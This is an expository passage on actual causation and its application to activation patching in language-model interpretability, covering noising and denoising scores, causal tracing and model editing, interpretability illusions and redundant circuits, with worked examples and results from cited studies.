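The choice of variables can also affect a verdict, just as the ranking of normality can. Suppose we add a variable OB, for "only Billy's rock hits", to the example in which both rocks hit at the same instant. OB is 1 if Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, and the bottle shatters if ST = 1 or OB = 1. These equations describe the same event correctly. But if we hold OB at its actual value of 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Under these equations, Suzy's throw is therefore a full cause and Billy's isn't even part of one, although both rocks hit together.

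Halpern discusses a similar example, in which lightning and a dropped match both start a forest fire, and regards the result as a feature. A modeller who includes such a variable has chosen to ask whether the fire came about through the lightning, and gets an answer. If the modeller adds matching variables for every way the fire could have started, the lightning and the match each become full causes.

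This defence works only if there are grounds for choosing one set of variables over another. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) compares the modeller to a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident and must be able to justify the model behind that argument. Halpern sees the dependence on a model as an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause often disagree about how to describe the situation, and explicit equations show where their descriptions differ. Even so, under this definition, "X caused Y" is incomplete until the speaker specifies the model.

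Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, criticise how the whole field has developed. Researchers propose a definition that fits the known examples, someone finds a counterexample, and they amend the definition to cover it. Most of the examples involve a few two-valued variables, and researchers use intuition to decide whether a verdict is right. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that nobody can be confident of such a definition beyond the examples already tried, particularly in complex systems where people have no intuitions to check it against. This objection is weaker for single but-for causes, on which Halpern's versions all agree, and strongest for verdicts that depend on a witness, because successive amendments have changed those verdicts.

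## What activation patching measures, and relative to what

A noising experiment that changes a network's answer is a but-for test. Suppose GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" first, but ranks "John" first when a researcher replaces head 9.9's activation with its activation on another sentence. Then the answer would have been different with that other activation. The structural equations come from the network's computation graph, and the witness is empty because the researcher holds nothing fixed. Any single event that passes the but-for test is an actual cause under every version of Halpern's definition, so the result supports a causal claim about this one answer, as long as the researcher treats the head's output as a single variable.

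Most published scores don't meet the but-for test, because they measure a change in the logit difference rather than a change of answer. A single patch also substitutes only one alternative value, while the test allows any, so a null result with one contrast input doesn't rule out a but-for cause.

If "any" alternative activation can mean any possible list of numbers, many components will pass the test, because a researcher can search for numbers that force the network to answer "John". Halpern held that a variable's range should reflect what could really have happened. For a network, the natural counterpart is to allow only activations that the component takes on real inputs. Several disputes about patching depend on whether researchers have kept to that restriction.

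Denoising is also a but-for test, but of the contrast run. If inserting the original activation makes "Mary" the top answer, then the component's *contrast* activation was a but-for cause of the network not answering "Mary" in that run. What this implies about the original run depends on how the component interacts with the rest of the network.

### What the two scores contain

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the relation between noising and denoising scores. In its notation, a is the original input, a′ is the contrast input, M is the component, and Y is the measure of effect, such as the logit difference. A component's bypass is everything that reaches later layers without passing through that component. For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer.

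Four runs are enough to compute everything:

- Y(a): the original run.
- Y(a′): the contrast run.
- Y(a, M(a′)): the noising run, with the original input and the component at its contrast value.
- Y(a′, M(a)): the denoising run, with the contrast input and the component at its original value.

Noising gives the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE):

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
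PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the interaction term:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

so NIE = PIE + INT. The PIE is what the component adds when its bypass carries the contrast input, and the NIE is what it adds when the bypass carries the original. INT is the difference that the state of the bypass makes. The labels need care, because Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect corresponds to what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE. Two papers that both report "indirect effects" may have measured different things.

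In the smallest examples, a component M and a bypass B both equal 1 on the original input and 0 on the contrast input.

| Output | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M or B: max(M, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| M and B: min(M, B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Sum: M + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The OR case has the same equation as the case of the two rocks that hit the bottle together. As in the small circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, noising misses the component in an OR and denoising misses it in an AND. The noising and denoising scores agree only when the two contributions are additive.

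Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe interaction as inflating or deflating the noising score. That description is fair if the aim is to isolate what flows through the component alone. It fits less well if the aim is to find out whether this answer depended on the component, because the rest of the network was in its original state during the run. For that aim, the NIE is the right measure, including the interaction. The PIE depends on supposing that the rest of the network was in a different state. Halpern's 2015 definition forbids such suppositions, while the 2005 definition permits them within limits.

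Even so, a researcher loses information by computing only the NIE. A component with an NIE of 0 may be half of an OR, or it may have nothing to do with the answer. The PIE is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### Why interaction is the normal case

The residual stream in a transformer carries the output of earlier layers past each component, which adds its own output to the stream. Attention, the MLPs and the rescaling steps in later layers respond nonlinearly to this sum, so the effect of changing either output generally depends on the other.

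Interaction's share of the noising score can depend on the size of the change. Suppose the measure Y is the square of a number in the stream. The number is 1 on the contrast input, and on the original input the component and the bypass each add 1 to it. Y is then 9 with both additions, 4 with either one alone and 1 with neither, so the NIE is 5, the PIE is 3 and INT is 2. If each adds only 0.1, the corresponding values of Y are 1.44, 1.21 and 1, so the NIE is 0.23, the PIE is 0.21 and INT is 0.02. Interaction is 40% of the noising score in the first case and about 9% in the second.

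Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in the component and in the bypass between the two inputs. Then

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the greatest curvature of the rest of the network)

where the curvature is taken over the region between the four runs. INT is a product of two changes, so it shrinks faster than either when the inputs are close together. It is exactly zero if the component or the bypass doesn't change, or if the effects of changing them add. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the patched activation of six heads gradually from its original to its contrast value, and INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

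Researchers often check their methods on transformers compiled from a known program with a tool called Tracr, since the right circuit is then known in advance. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, so most contributions simply add up. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component on any pair of inputs. A method can therefore do well on this benchmark without being able to handle interactions, which are common in trained networks.

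### How the rankings change

Researchers usually rank components by score and study those at the top. To see whether interaction affects the ranking, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models once by average NIE and once by average PIE, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two inputs differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation between noising and denoising results is 0.996. For the IOI task, it is 0.919 when the contrast sentence swaps the names and 0.509 when it has three different names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the three-name contrast gives a correlation of 0.15, so a researcher using noising there would study largely different heads than one using denoising.

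The scores and ranks of five heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small explain these numbers. Each score is an average over 1,000 pairs of sentences with the three-name contrast, and each rank is among all 144 heads.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
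| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 copies "Mary" to the output, and by PIE it is the most important head in the network. Yet replacing its activation in the original run lowers the logit difference, which averages about 3.5, by only 0.294, partly because other heads change what they do. Noising head 9.6, which has the same function, even makes the right answer more likely on average. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 show the reverse pattern. They send later heads a signal about the repeated name, and that signal has almost no effect when a researcher inserts it alone into a run where no name repeats.

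Neither ranking is the single correct one. Part of head 9.9's high PIE comes from earlier heads, because its saved activation already includes their effects. Ranking by PIE instead of NIE would drop nearly all the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads from the top 26, even though the name movers depend on them.

The effects also vary widely around these averages. The margin of error that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for head 9.9 implies that its NIE has a standard deviation of about 0.6 across sentences, twice the mean. If the values followed a bell curve, noising this head would raise the score of the right answer on roughly three sentences in ten.

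Groups of components also interact. Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. This is because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on the state of the circuit. Noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is in its original state, but raises it by about 1.1 when the circuit is also noised.

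### The contrast input is part of the claim

Choosing a contrast input close to the original can reduce interaction, but a patch can't reveal a contribution that the two inputs share. In the IOI results, the noising and denoising rankings nearly agree under the swapped-name contrast, but all four induction heads drop out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second under the three-name contrast. The swapped sentence still repeats a name, so a head that signals repetition signals much the same thing in both sentences.

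The two contrasts suit different questions. A sentence that repeats "Mary" gives the network a reason to answer "John", so it suits the question of why the network chose "Mary" rather than "John". A sentence about Anna, Peter and Susan gives it no reason to choose either, so it suits the question of why the network had any preference between the two names. Head 5.5 matters a great deal to the second question and much less to the first. The claim "Head 5.5 caused the answer" is incomplete without specifying what the answer is being compared with, much as a causal claim under Halpern's definition is incomplete without a model.

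### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known use of denoising is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. Their method has three runs:

1. The network reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves all the activations.
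2. She adds random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" and runs the network again. It usually loses the answer.
3. She repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation, and records how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

In the notation above, the recovery is a PIE, with probability as the measure and the noisy run as the contrast. Meng and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right completion by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. When they restored only MLP outputs at that token, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject while the network processes the subject's name.

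This is a denoising result, so it does not show that the answer in the original run depended on the restored activation. It also locates the effect less precisely than the phrase "layer 15" suggests, because researchers who trace MLPs usually restore several adjacent layers at once.

The noise is also a problem because its standard deviation is three times that of the vectors, so the corrupted input doesn't correspond to a sentence about another tower, or to any sentence. Zhang and Nanda point out that replacing the subject with another real one, such as a landmark in a different city, gives the network the kind of input it normally processes. The replacement also supplies a specific rival answer, which the logit difference requires. Meng and colleagues found their results stable under different amounts of noise, so the pattern doesn't depend on one noise level. But with noise as the contrast,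 a tracing score explains why the network output "Seattle" rather than no particular answer.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing the weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), alters one weight matrix in one MLP so that the pattern for "Space Needle" produces an output that leads to "Paris". The edits worked well, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the middle MLPs store facts.

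Hase, Bansal and colleagues challenged this argument in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then edited each fact at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default layer for ROME, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

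Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer from a noised subject. The researchers concluded that tracing reveals where a network carries information, while editing reveals where an intervention can best change what the network expresses.

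Later work supports that distinction and weakens the idea that a successful edit confirms a location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied edits that make a 7-billion-parameter model answer more truthfully. An earlier method had identified 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where the model represents truthfulness. A simple edit at those heads worked much better than the same kind of edit at random heads. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads, edits at 16 random heads were often as effective as edits at the chosen ones. They also tested 24 single heads picked at random, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough.

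We should expect this from a but-for test that doesn't restrict the alternatives. Optimising an edit means searching a huge range of values for one that produces the desired answer, and many components have enough influence on the output for such a value to exist. Success shows that the component could control the answer, but not that its actual activation caused the answer in an ordinary run.

Tracing can be useful for editing, though the evidence varies from model to model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best ones to edit (correlation 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, although tracing, ablation and gradient methods all agreed on the location. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for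 Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses tracing to choose which layers to edit. Its method treats formulas and worked instances of the same rule separately, because tracing placed formulas in layers 2–4 of GPT-J and instances in layers 13–15.

Other results suggest that a trace may be too unstable to serve as a guide, or may pick out the wrong stage of the computation. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports tracing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) presents evidence that tracing favours components that extract a fact for the output over those that look it up, which makes edits guided by it less robust.

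### Twelve neurons and two replacements

Whether a component appears to matter can depend on the replacement value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities with two options each, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". He selected 12 MLP neurons whose removal had a large effect, and measured the margin between the logits of the right and wrong letters.

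Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had practically no effect. The result held for rephrasings of the original questions and for ten new questions, where the same neurons accounted for 24% of the margin. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons matter.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the values they took on other capital questions. The margin hardly moved, even when the other question had the opposite letter as its right answer, because the activations were almost the same every time. They typically differed from their average by 0.12, while their typical size was 2.53. Setting them to zero moved them about 20 times as far as changing the question did.

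Neither experiment shows that these neurons were a but-for cause of the answer "A", since a 27% cut normally leaves the right letter well ahead. If the outcome is instead the size of the margin, whether the neurons count as a cause depends on what replaces their activations. Zeroing them shows that the network relies on a steady signal from these neurons. Swapping shows that, within this set of questions, the signal has no detectable connection with which city is correct.

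Someone who asks what caused this answer usually wants to know why the network chose Paris over Stockholm, and the swap is the better experiment for that question. The neurons are like the oxygen in a house fire. The fire needs oxygen, but nobody would normally name it as the cause, and that judgement depends on what people regard as normal.

The swap can detect only what varies across the chosen inputs, so it misses any contribution that stays constant. Zero ablation can detect a constant contribution, which would matter to an engineer who wanted to know which parts the network can do without. Yavuz's finding is about capital questions compared with other capital questions. If these neurons respond to the multiple-choice format, swapping in values from a different kind of text might have a large effect.

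The two replacements sometimes agree. In a second study, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For neurons he selected by zero ablation in the larger Qwen3-1.7B, values from an unrelated question did about as much damage as zeros. Those neurons evidently carried something that varied with the question. A researcher who uses only zeroing and a random control can't tell which kind of group she has found.

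### When the patch creates the effect

A patch can measure something other than what the researcher intended, and it can also produce an effect through a route that the network wasn't using. This second risk is greatest when researchers patch a direction in activation space instead of a whole component. They do so because a network often seems to represent a feature as a direction that spans many neurons. To patch a direction, they change how far the activation extends in that direction and leave the rest unchanged.

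Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this can mislead, and a network with three hidden units is enough to illustrate it. Given an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

so the network returns x. The third unit does all the work. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected but dormant, because it is always 0.

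Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in the activation from x = 5 along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the difference in unit 1 has switched on unit 2, which plays no part in any ordinary run. The researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input.

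Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They searched automatically for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching along the direction they found in the layer 8 MLP reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that is disconnected from the output, and so should not matter, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP did not reduce the logit difference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It reversed the ranking of the names on 74.8% of prompts, and its effect remained large without the disconnected part.

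They also connect this to the dispute about editing. They prove that for any patch along one direction of an MLP, some rank-one edit to the weights has the same effect on that MLP's output at the patched token. ROME makes edits of this kind. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed almost anywhere.

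Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they argue that good explanations also fail the test for it. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that unit 3 carries the input. Yet if the disconnected part of that direction is removed, in the geometric sense that Makelov and colleagues use, patching changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the right answer would count as an illusion. Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction reversed the ranking on just 4.2% of prompts, which they read as a failure to find anything. In another experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it had little chance of capturing anything general.

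The objection to the test succeeds, and the 4.2% matters for anyone who insists on but-for causes of answers, since the patch rarely changed the answer. Makelov and colleagues themselves say the effect is probably strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. But the reply doesn't remove the problem for causal claims about a particular run. Wu and colleagues describe dormant pathways as simple facts about how a network works. What the network would do if unit 2 were 2 is a poor guide to what produced the output when unit 2 was 0, as it is on every possible input.

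Restricting patching to real activations lets us distinguish the two patches in the example. Patching unit 3 sets it to 5, a value it takes whenever the input is 5, while patching along the misleading direction sets unit 2 to a value it never takes. This test depends on treating the units as the variables. Wu and colleagues are right that the mathematics doesn't single out one set of axes, so the choice of variables has to be justified separately, as with Suzy and Billy.

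Even if each part stays within its normal range, the combination may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's natural activations fill a circle, taking one coordinate from one point and the other coordinate from another can give a point outside the circle, up to 1.41 times the radius from the centre. They tested three common intervention methods and found such departures in all of them. Even ordinary noising combines one input's component with another input's bypass, a mixture that may not arise from any text.

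Grant and colleagues also construct a case in which the departure from natural activations changes the explanation. A small network sorts inputs into classes A and B using three hidden units, the third of which is inactive for every natural input. When a researcher adds the average difference between the classes to inputs from class B, the network assigns them to A, as intended. But for one kind of input, the new classification comes entirely from the third unit. When they moved the altered activations back into the range of natural class A activations, the classification no longer changed.

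Some departures from natural activations have no effect on later layers, so they don't undermine claims about the network's overall behaviour. Grant and colleagues also trained an intervention method with a penalty for departing from natural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departures without making the interventions less accurate. They acknowledge that smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out. An intervention that looks harmless in one context can also change the answer in another, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their patched activations lie from natural ones and repeat the experiment in varied contexts.

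## Redundant causes

A component with a noising score of zero may be irrelevant, or it may be one of two components that can each produce the output alone. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this ambiguity biases interpretability research in a predictable direction.

### Why single patches could miss causes

Mueller's argument has three premises:

1. A search that intervenes on one component at a time keeps a component only if the output changes, so it tests for but-for causes.
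2. When several components operate at once and each is enough for the outcome, removing one of them changes nothing, so none of them passes the test.
3. Trained neural networks contain many such components.

If all three are true, these searches consistently miss the same kind of cause, so running them on more prompts of the same type wouldn't help.

The first premise is accurate for noising and ablation, though not for denoising. The second is the case of the two rocks that hit the bottle together. In Mueller's version for a network, neurons A₁ and A₂ both raise the activation of a component B. Either one alone takes B close to its maximum, where B's response flattens out, so ablating only one hardly affects B. The two neurons can have different functions. For example, A₁ might detect geographical terms and A₂ political terms, while B favours the names of countries. Ablating either neuron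 would then have little effect on B when a question contains both kinds of term. A researcher could still discover both neurons by including questions that activate only one of them at a time.

Only the third premise needs evidence. Mueller cites studies that found redundancy in trained networks, and points out that engineers can often prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, with little loss of performance. That evidence is weaker than the premise requires. A neuron that engineers can prune without loss may be one of several sufficient causes, but it may also have been doing nothing. And a smaller network may be able to learn the same task even if the larger one wasn't performing it several times over.

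### Three components with a ceiling

A small example shows what a one-at-a-time search would miss. Three components, A, B and C, each have the value 1 when active and 0 when removed. They determine a score

Y = min(1, 0.6(A + B + C))

and the network answers "yes" if Y is above 0.5. In the run we want to explain, all three are active.

| Components removed | 0.6 × sum | Y | Fall in Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
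| None | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Any one | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Any two | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | No |

If a researcher removes one component at a time, all three get a score of zero, the same as a component with no connection to the output, even though removing all three together would have changed the answer to "no".

Halpern's 2015 definition gives a more useful result. The three components are a joint cause, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Removing A alone doesn't change the answer, even with B and C held at their actual values, because both are active. Removing two components leaves Y at 0.6, which is still a "yes". Removing all three changes the answer to "no", and removing any smaller group doesn't, under any witness.

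The verdict depends on which outcome the researcher wants to explain. If she asks why Y equalled 1 rather than why the answer was "yes", removing any two components is enough to change the outcome. Each pair is therefore a joint cause, and each component's degree rises to 1/2.

Denoising identifies all three components. If none is active at first, restoring any one of them raises Y from 0 to 0.6 and produces a "yes". But the scores aren't shares of the total, because they add up to 1.8, while restoring all three components raises Y by only 1. For removal, the single scores add up to 0, but removing all three components lowers Y by 1. When components are redundant in this way, removing the group has a larger effect than the single removals combined, so researchers can look for redundancy in real networks by checking for this difference.

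### AND, OR and ADDER structures

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the connections in a circuit by how the receiving component combines its inputs. An AND receiver needs all its senders, and an OR receiver needs only one. In an ADDER structure, each sender contributes its own amount independently of the others.

Heimersheim and Nanda showed with small circuits that noising single components misses both halves of an OR, yet search algorithms often report one half. Chen and colleagues explain that this happens because a greedy search goes through the connections in order and permanently removes each one whose removal makes little difference. Suppose that either A₁ or A₂ can activate the receiver, and the search tries A₁ first. Removing A₁ changes nothing, so the search leaves it out. The receiver now relies on A₂ alone, so removing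 A₂ has a large effect and the search keeps it. If the search had begun with A₂, it would have kept A₁ instead.

The same thing happens when a greedy search denoises an AND. The search restores A₁ to its original value in the contrast run, but nothing changes because A₂ still has its contrast value. It therefore marks A₁ as irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring A₂ then activates the receiver, so the search credits A₂ alone.

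Some other algorithms estimate effects from gradients. They score each connection while all the others are intact, so with noising they miss both inputs to an OR. Algorithms that learn which connections to keep usually retain only one input, because they penalise large circuits and the second input adds nothing to performance. Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions on a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, built to contain each structure in turn.

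In the three-component example, a greedy search that checks only whether the answer changes would discard A, then B, and return C as the whole circuit. C alone would have been enough for a "yes", but A and B each did everything C did, and a search in a different order would have returned one of them instead.

To avoid this, Chen and colleagues run both kinds of search. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the labels fitted the known functions of the heads. The OR connections into a component almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. The AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head.

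The labels were then tested by removing either one or two connections of the same type into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver, and measuring the change in the network's output probabilities. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. The OR result is weak evidence, because a connection gets that label only if the noising search did not select it. The AND and ADDER results are more informative, because the labelling rule doesn't guarantee what a second removal will do.

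The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER connections depended on the search algorithm. ACDC, a greedy search, produced nearly equal numbers of each. EAP, which uses gradients, produced far fewer OR connections. EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep, produced few AND or OR connections, so most of its connections were ADDERs. ADDER structures also contributed the most to the output.

These figures change with the search algorithm, so they don't measure how common OR structures are in GPT-2 small. The researchers also aimed for the same number of connections in the noising and denoising circuits, because a larger noising circuit would cause them to mislabel some ADDERs as ANDs. But if two circuits are the same size, each must have the same number of connections that the other lacks. The balance between AND and OR in the ACDC results may therefore come partly from this matching.

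Combining the two directions also fails for some structures. Suppose a receiver is active if at least two of its three senders are. Removing one sender when all three are active changes nothing, and neither does restoring one when none is active. Each sender therefore scores zero in both directions, although the receiver depends entirely on the three of them.

### Disjoint groups of neurons that change the answer

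Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He also conceded that when several components promote the same output, their effects often add up, in which case patching them one at a time would identify each one. Later experiments have found many cases in which no single component determines the answer, but they have not clearly shown that several components were each sufficient in the same run.

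A demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, prompted Yavuz's second study, which is one of the most thorough. The model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but after the researchers removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". Yavuz wanted to know how much of such a group is needed to change the answer, and whether a different group could have done the same.

He wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question that a model answered correctly by a sufficient margin, he selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In this example, he counted the answer as changed if the model now scored "Simba" above "Scar". The answer changed for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and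 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never changed the answer.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. In the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Across the three models, the full group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 20 of these none of the 12 neurons could do so alone. A researcher who tested the neurons only one at a time would have missed their joint effect in those 20 cases.

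Yavuz also looked for pairs of subsets that had no neurons in common but could each change the answer. He found such pairs for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. This suggests that the original answer in these cases needed both subsets, just as the thick bottle breaks only if both rocks hit it. If patching either subset alone is enough to lose "Scar", then "Scar" depended on both. If the two subsets had overdetermined "Scar", patching either one alone would have left the answer unchanged.

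Only the new answer, "Simba", is overdetermined, and only if a researcher patches both subsets at once. Each patch is then sufficient to produce "Simba", but the researcher introduced both causes.

Disjoint subsets can also arise without redundancy. Suppose "Scar" leads "Simba" by 2 logits, and patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5, with the effects adding up. Any five neurons are enough to reverse the lead, so two separate groups of five can each change the answer. If the lead were 4 logits, it would take nine neurons, and 12 neurons are too few for two separate groups of nine. Only the model's initial lead differs between the two cases.

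Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Of the 15 cases with an initial lead below 4 logits, 13 had disjoint subsets that changed the answer, compared with 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. He treats this comparison as exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

The sizes of the effects are further evidence against overdetermination among these neurons. A model that adds the individual effects fitted the data well. Subsets typically had about 80% of the effect predicted from the single-neuron scores, whereas removing a group in the three-component example had a larger effect than predicted. However, Yavuz chose the neurons for their individual effects, measured or estimated, so he may have excluded neurons that matter only in combination.

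### Small sets that can produce the answer alone

To show overdetermination, researchers need evidence that each of several sets of components is enough to produce the original answer. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested this more directly. He trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and divided it into 46,080 components, each an MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head. At the position where the model predicts the next token, he kept a small set of components, set the rest to zero, let the kept ones recompute, and checked whether the model still predicted the same token.

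The smallest sets Oskin found had a median of eight components. Eight randomly chosen components did not produce the right token in any of the 115 predictions he tested. He excluded the 12% of predictions in the original sample that the model could make with no components at that position.

Oskin then ran the search from two starting points. When both runs succeeded, the two sets shared at least half their members in about half of the cases and had no members in common in a fifth. He considers this the expected result for an overdetermined prediction.

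But setting everything else to zero also removes any components that lower the answer's lead. Suppose that two groups of components each add 3 to the lead, while the rest of the network subtracts 4. The lead is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If a researcher keeps only one group and zeroes everything else, the lead is 3, so each group passes Oskin's test. But if she removes one group from the intact network, the lead becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and the answer changes. Each group is therefore a but-for cause, and the answer isn't overdetermined.

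This possibility is realistic for Oskin's model, in which the contributions against the predicted token were typically 20 times as large as the net contribution in its favour. However, he repeated a version of the search with a more natural background, replacing the zeros with a linear approximation of what each layer normally passes on. The sets were about the same size (a median of 18 components, compared with 16 for the same search with zeros), so small sets are not just a result of emptying the network. It remains unclear whether this background restores the specific contributions against the answer that were present in the original run. A more decisive test would remove one sufficient set while the rest of the network ran normally, then do the same with the other. If the answer stayed the same after each removal but changed when both sets were removed together, it would depend on neither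 set alone.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform the IOI task with all connections outside the circuit set to zero, and that overlap as little as possible. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. The two circuits shared only 96 connections.

The team also removed each circuit separately and kept the rest of the network. Accuracy fell to about 46% both times, which is close to chance when there are two names. Yet removing the first circuit leaves nearly all of the second in place. If the two circuits were like Suzy's and Billy's rocks, the second should have been enough to preserve the answer. The 96 connections they share may be essential to both. The search also favoured circuits whose removal would disrupt the task, so it may have missed redundant ones. Even so,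 a circuit that can do a task in isolation can't necessarily do it within the rest of the network after another circuit is removed.

### Three connections in GPT-2 small

A smaller experiment in the same study is the clearest example of what single removals can miss. Chen, Jin and colleagues identified connections from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. They removed every combination of these three connections from the otherwise intact network.

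| Connections removed | Accuracy on the IOI task |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

A receiver that needs two of its three senders produces this pattern. Removing one connection from the intact network has almost no effect, and neither does restoring one after all three are removed. A researcher would have to change two at once to discover that any of them matters. The averages also imply that, for any two of these connections, the network answers about 68% of prompts correctly when either one is removed alone but fails on those same prompts when both are removed.

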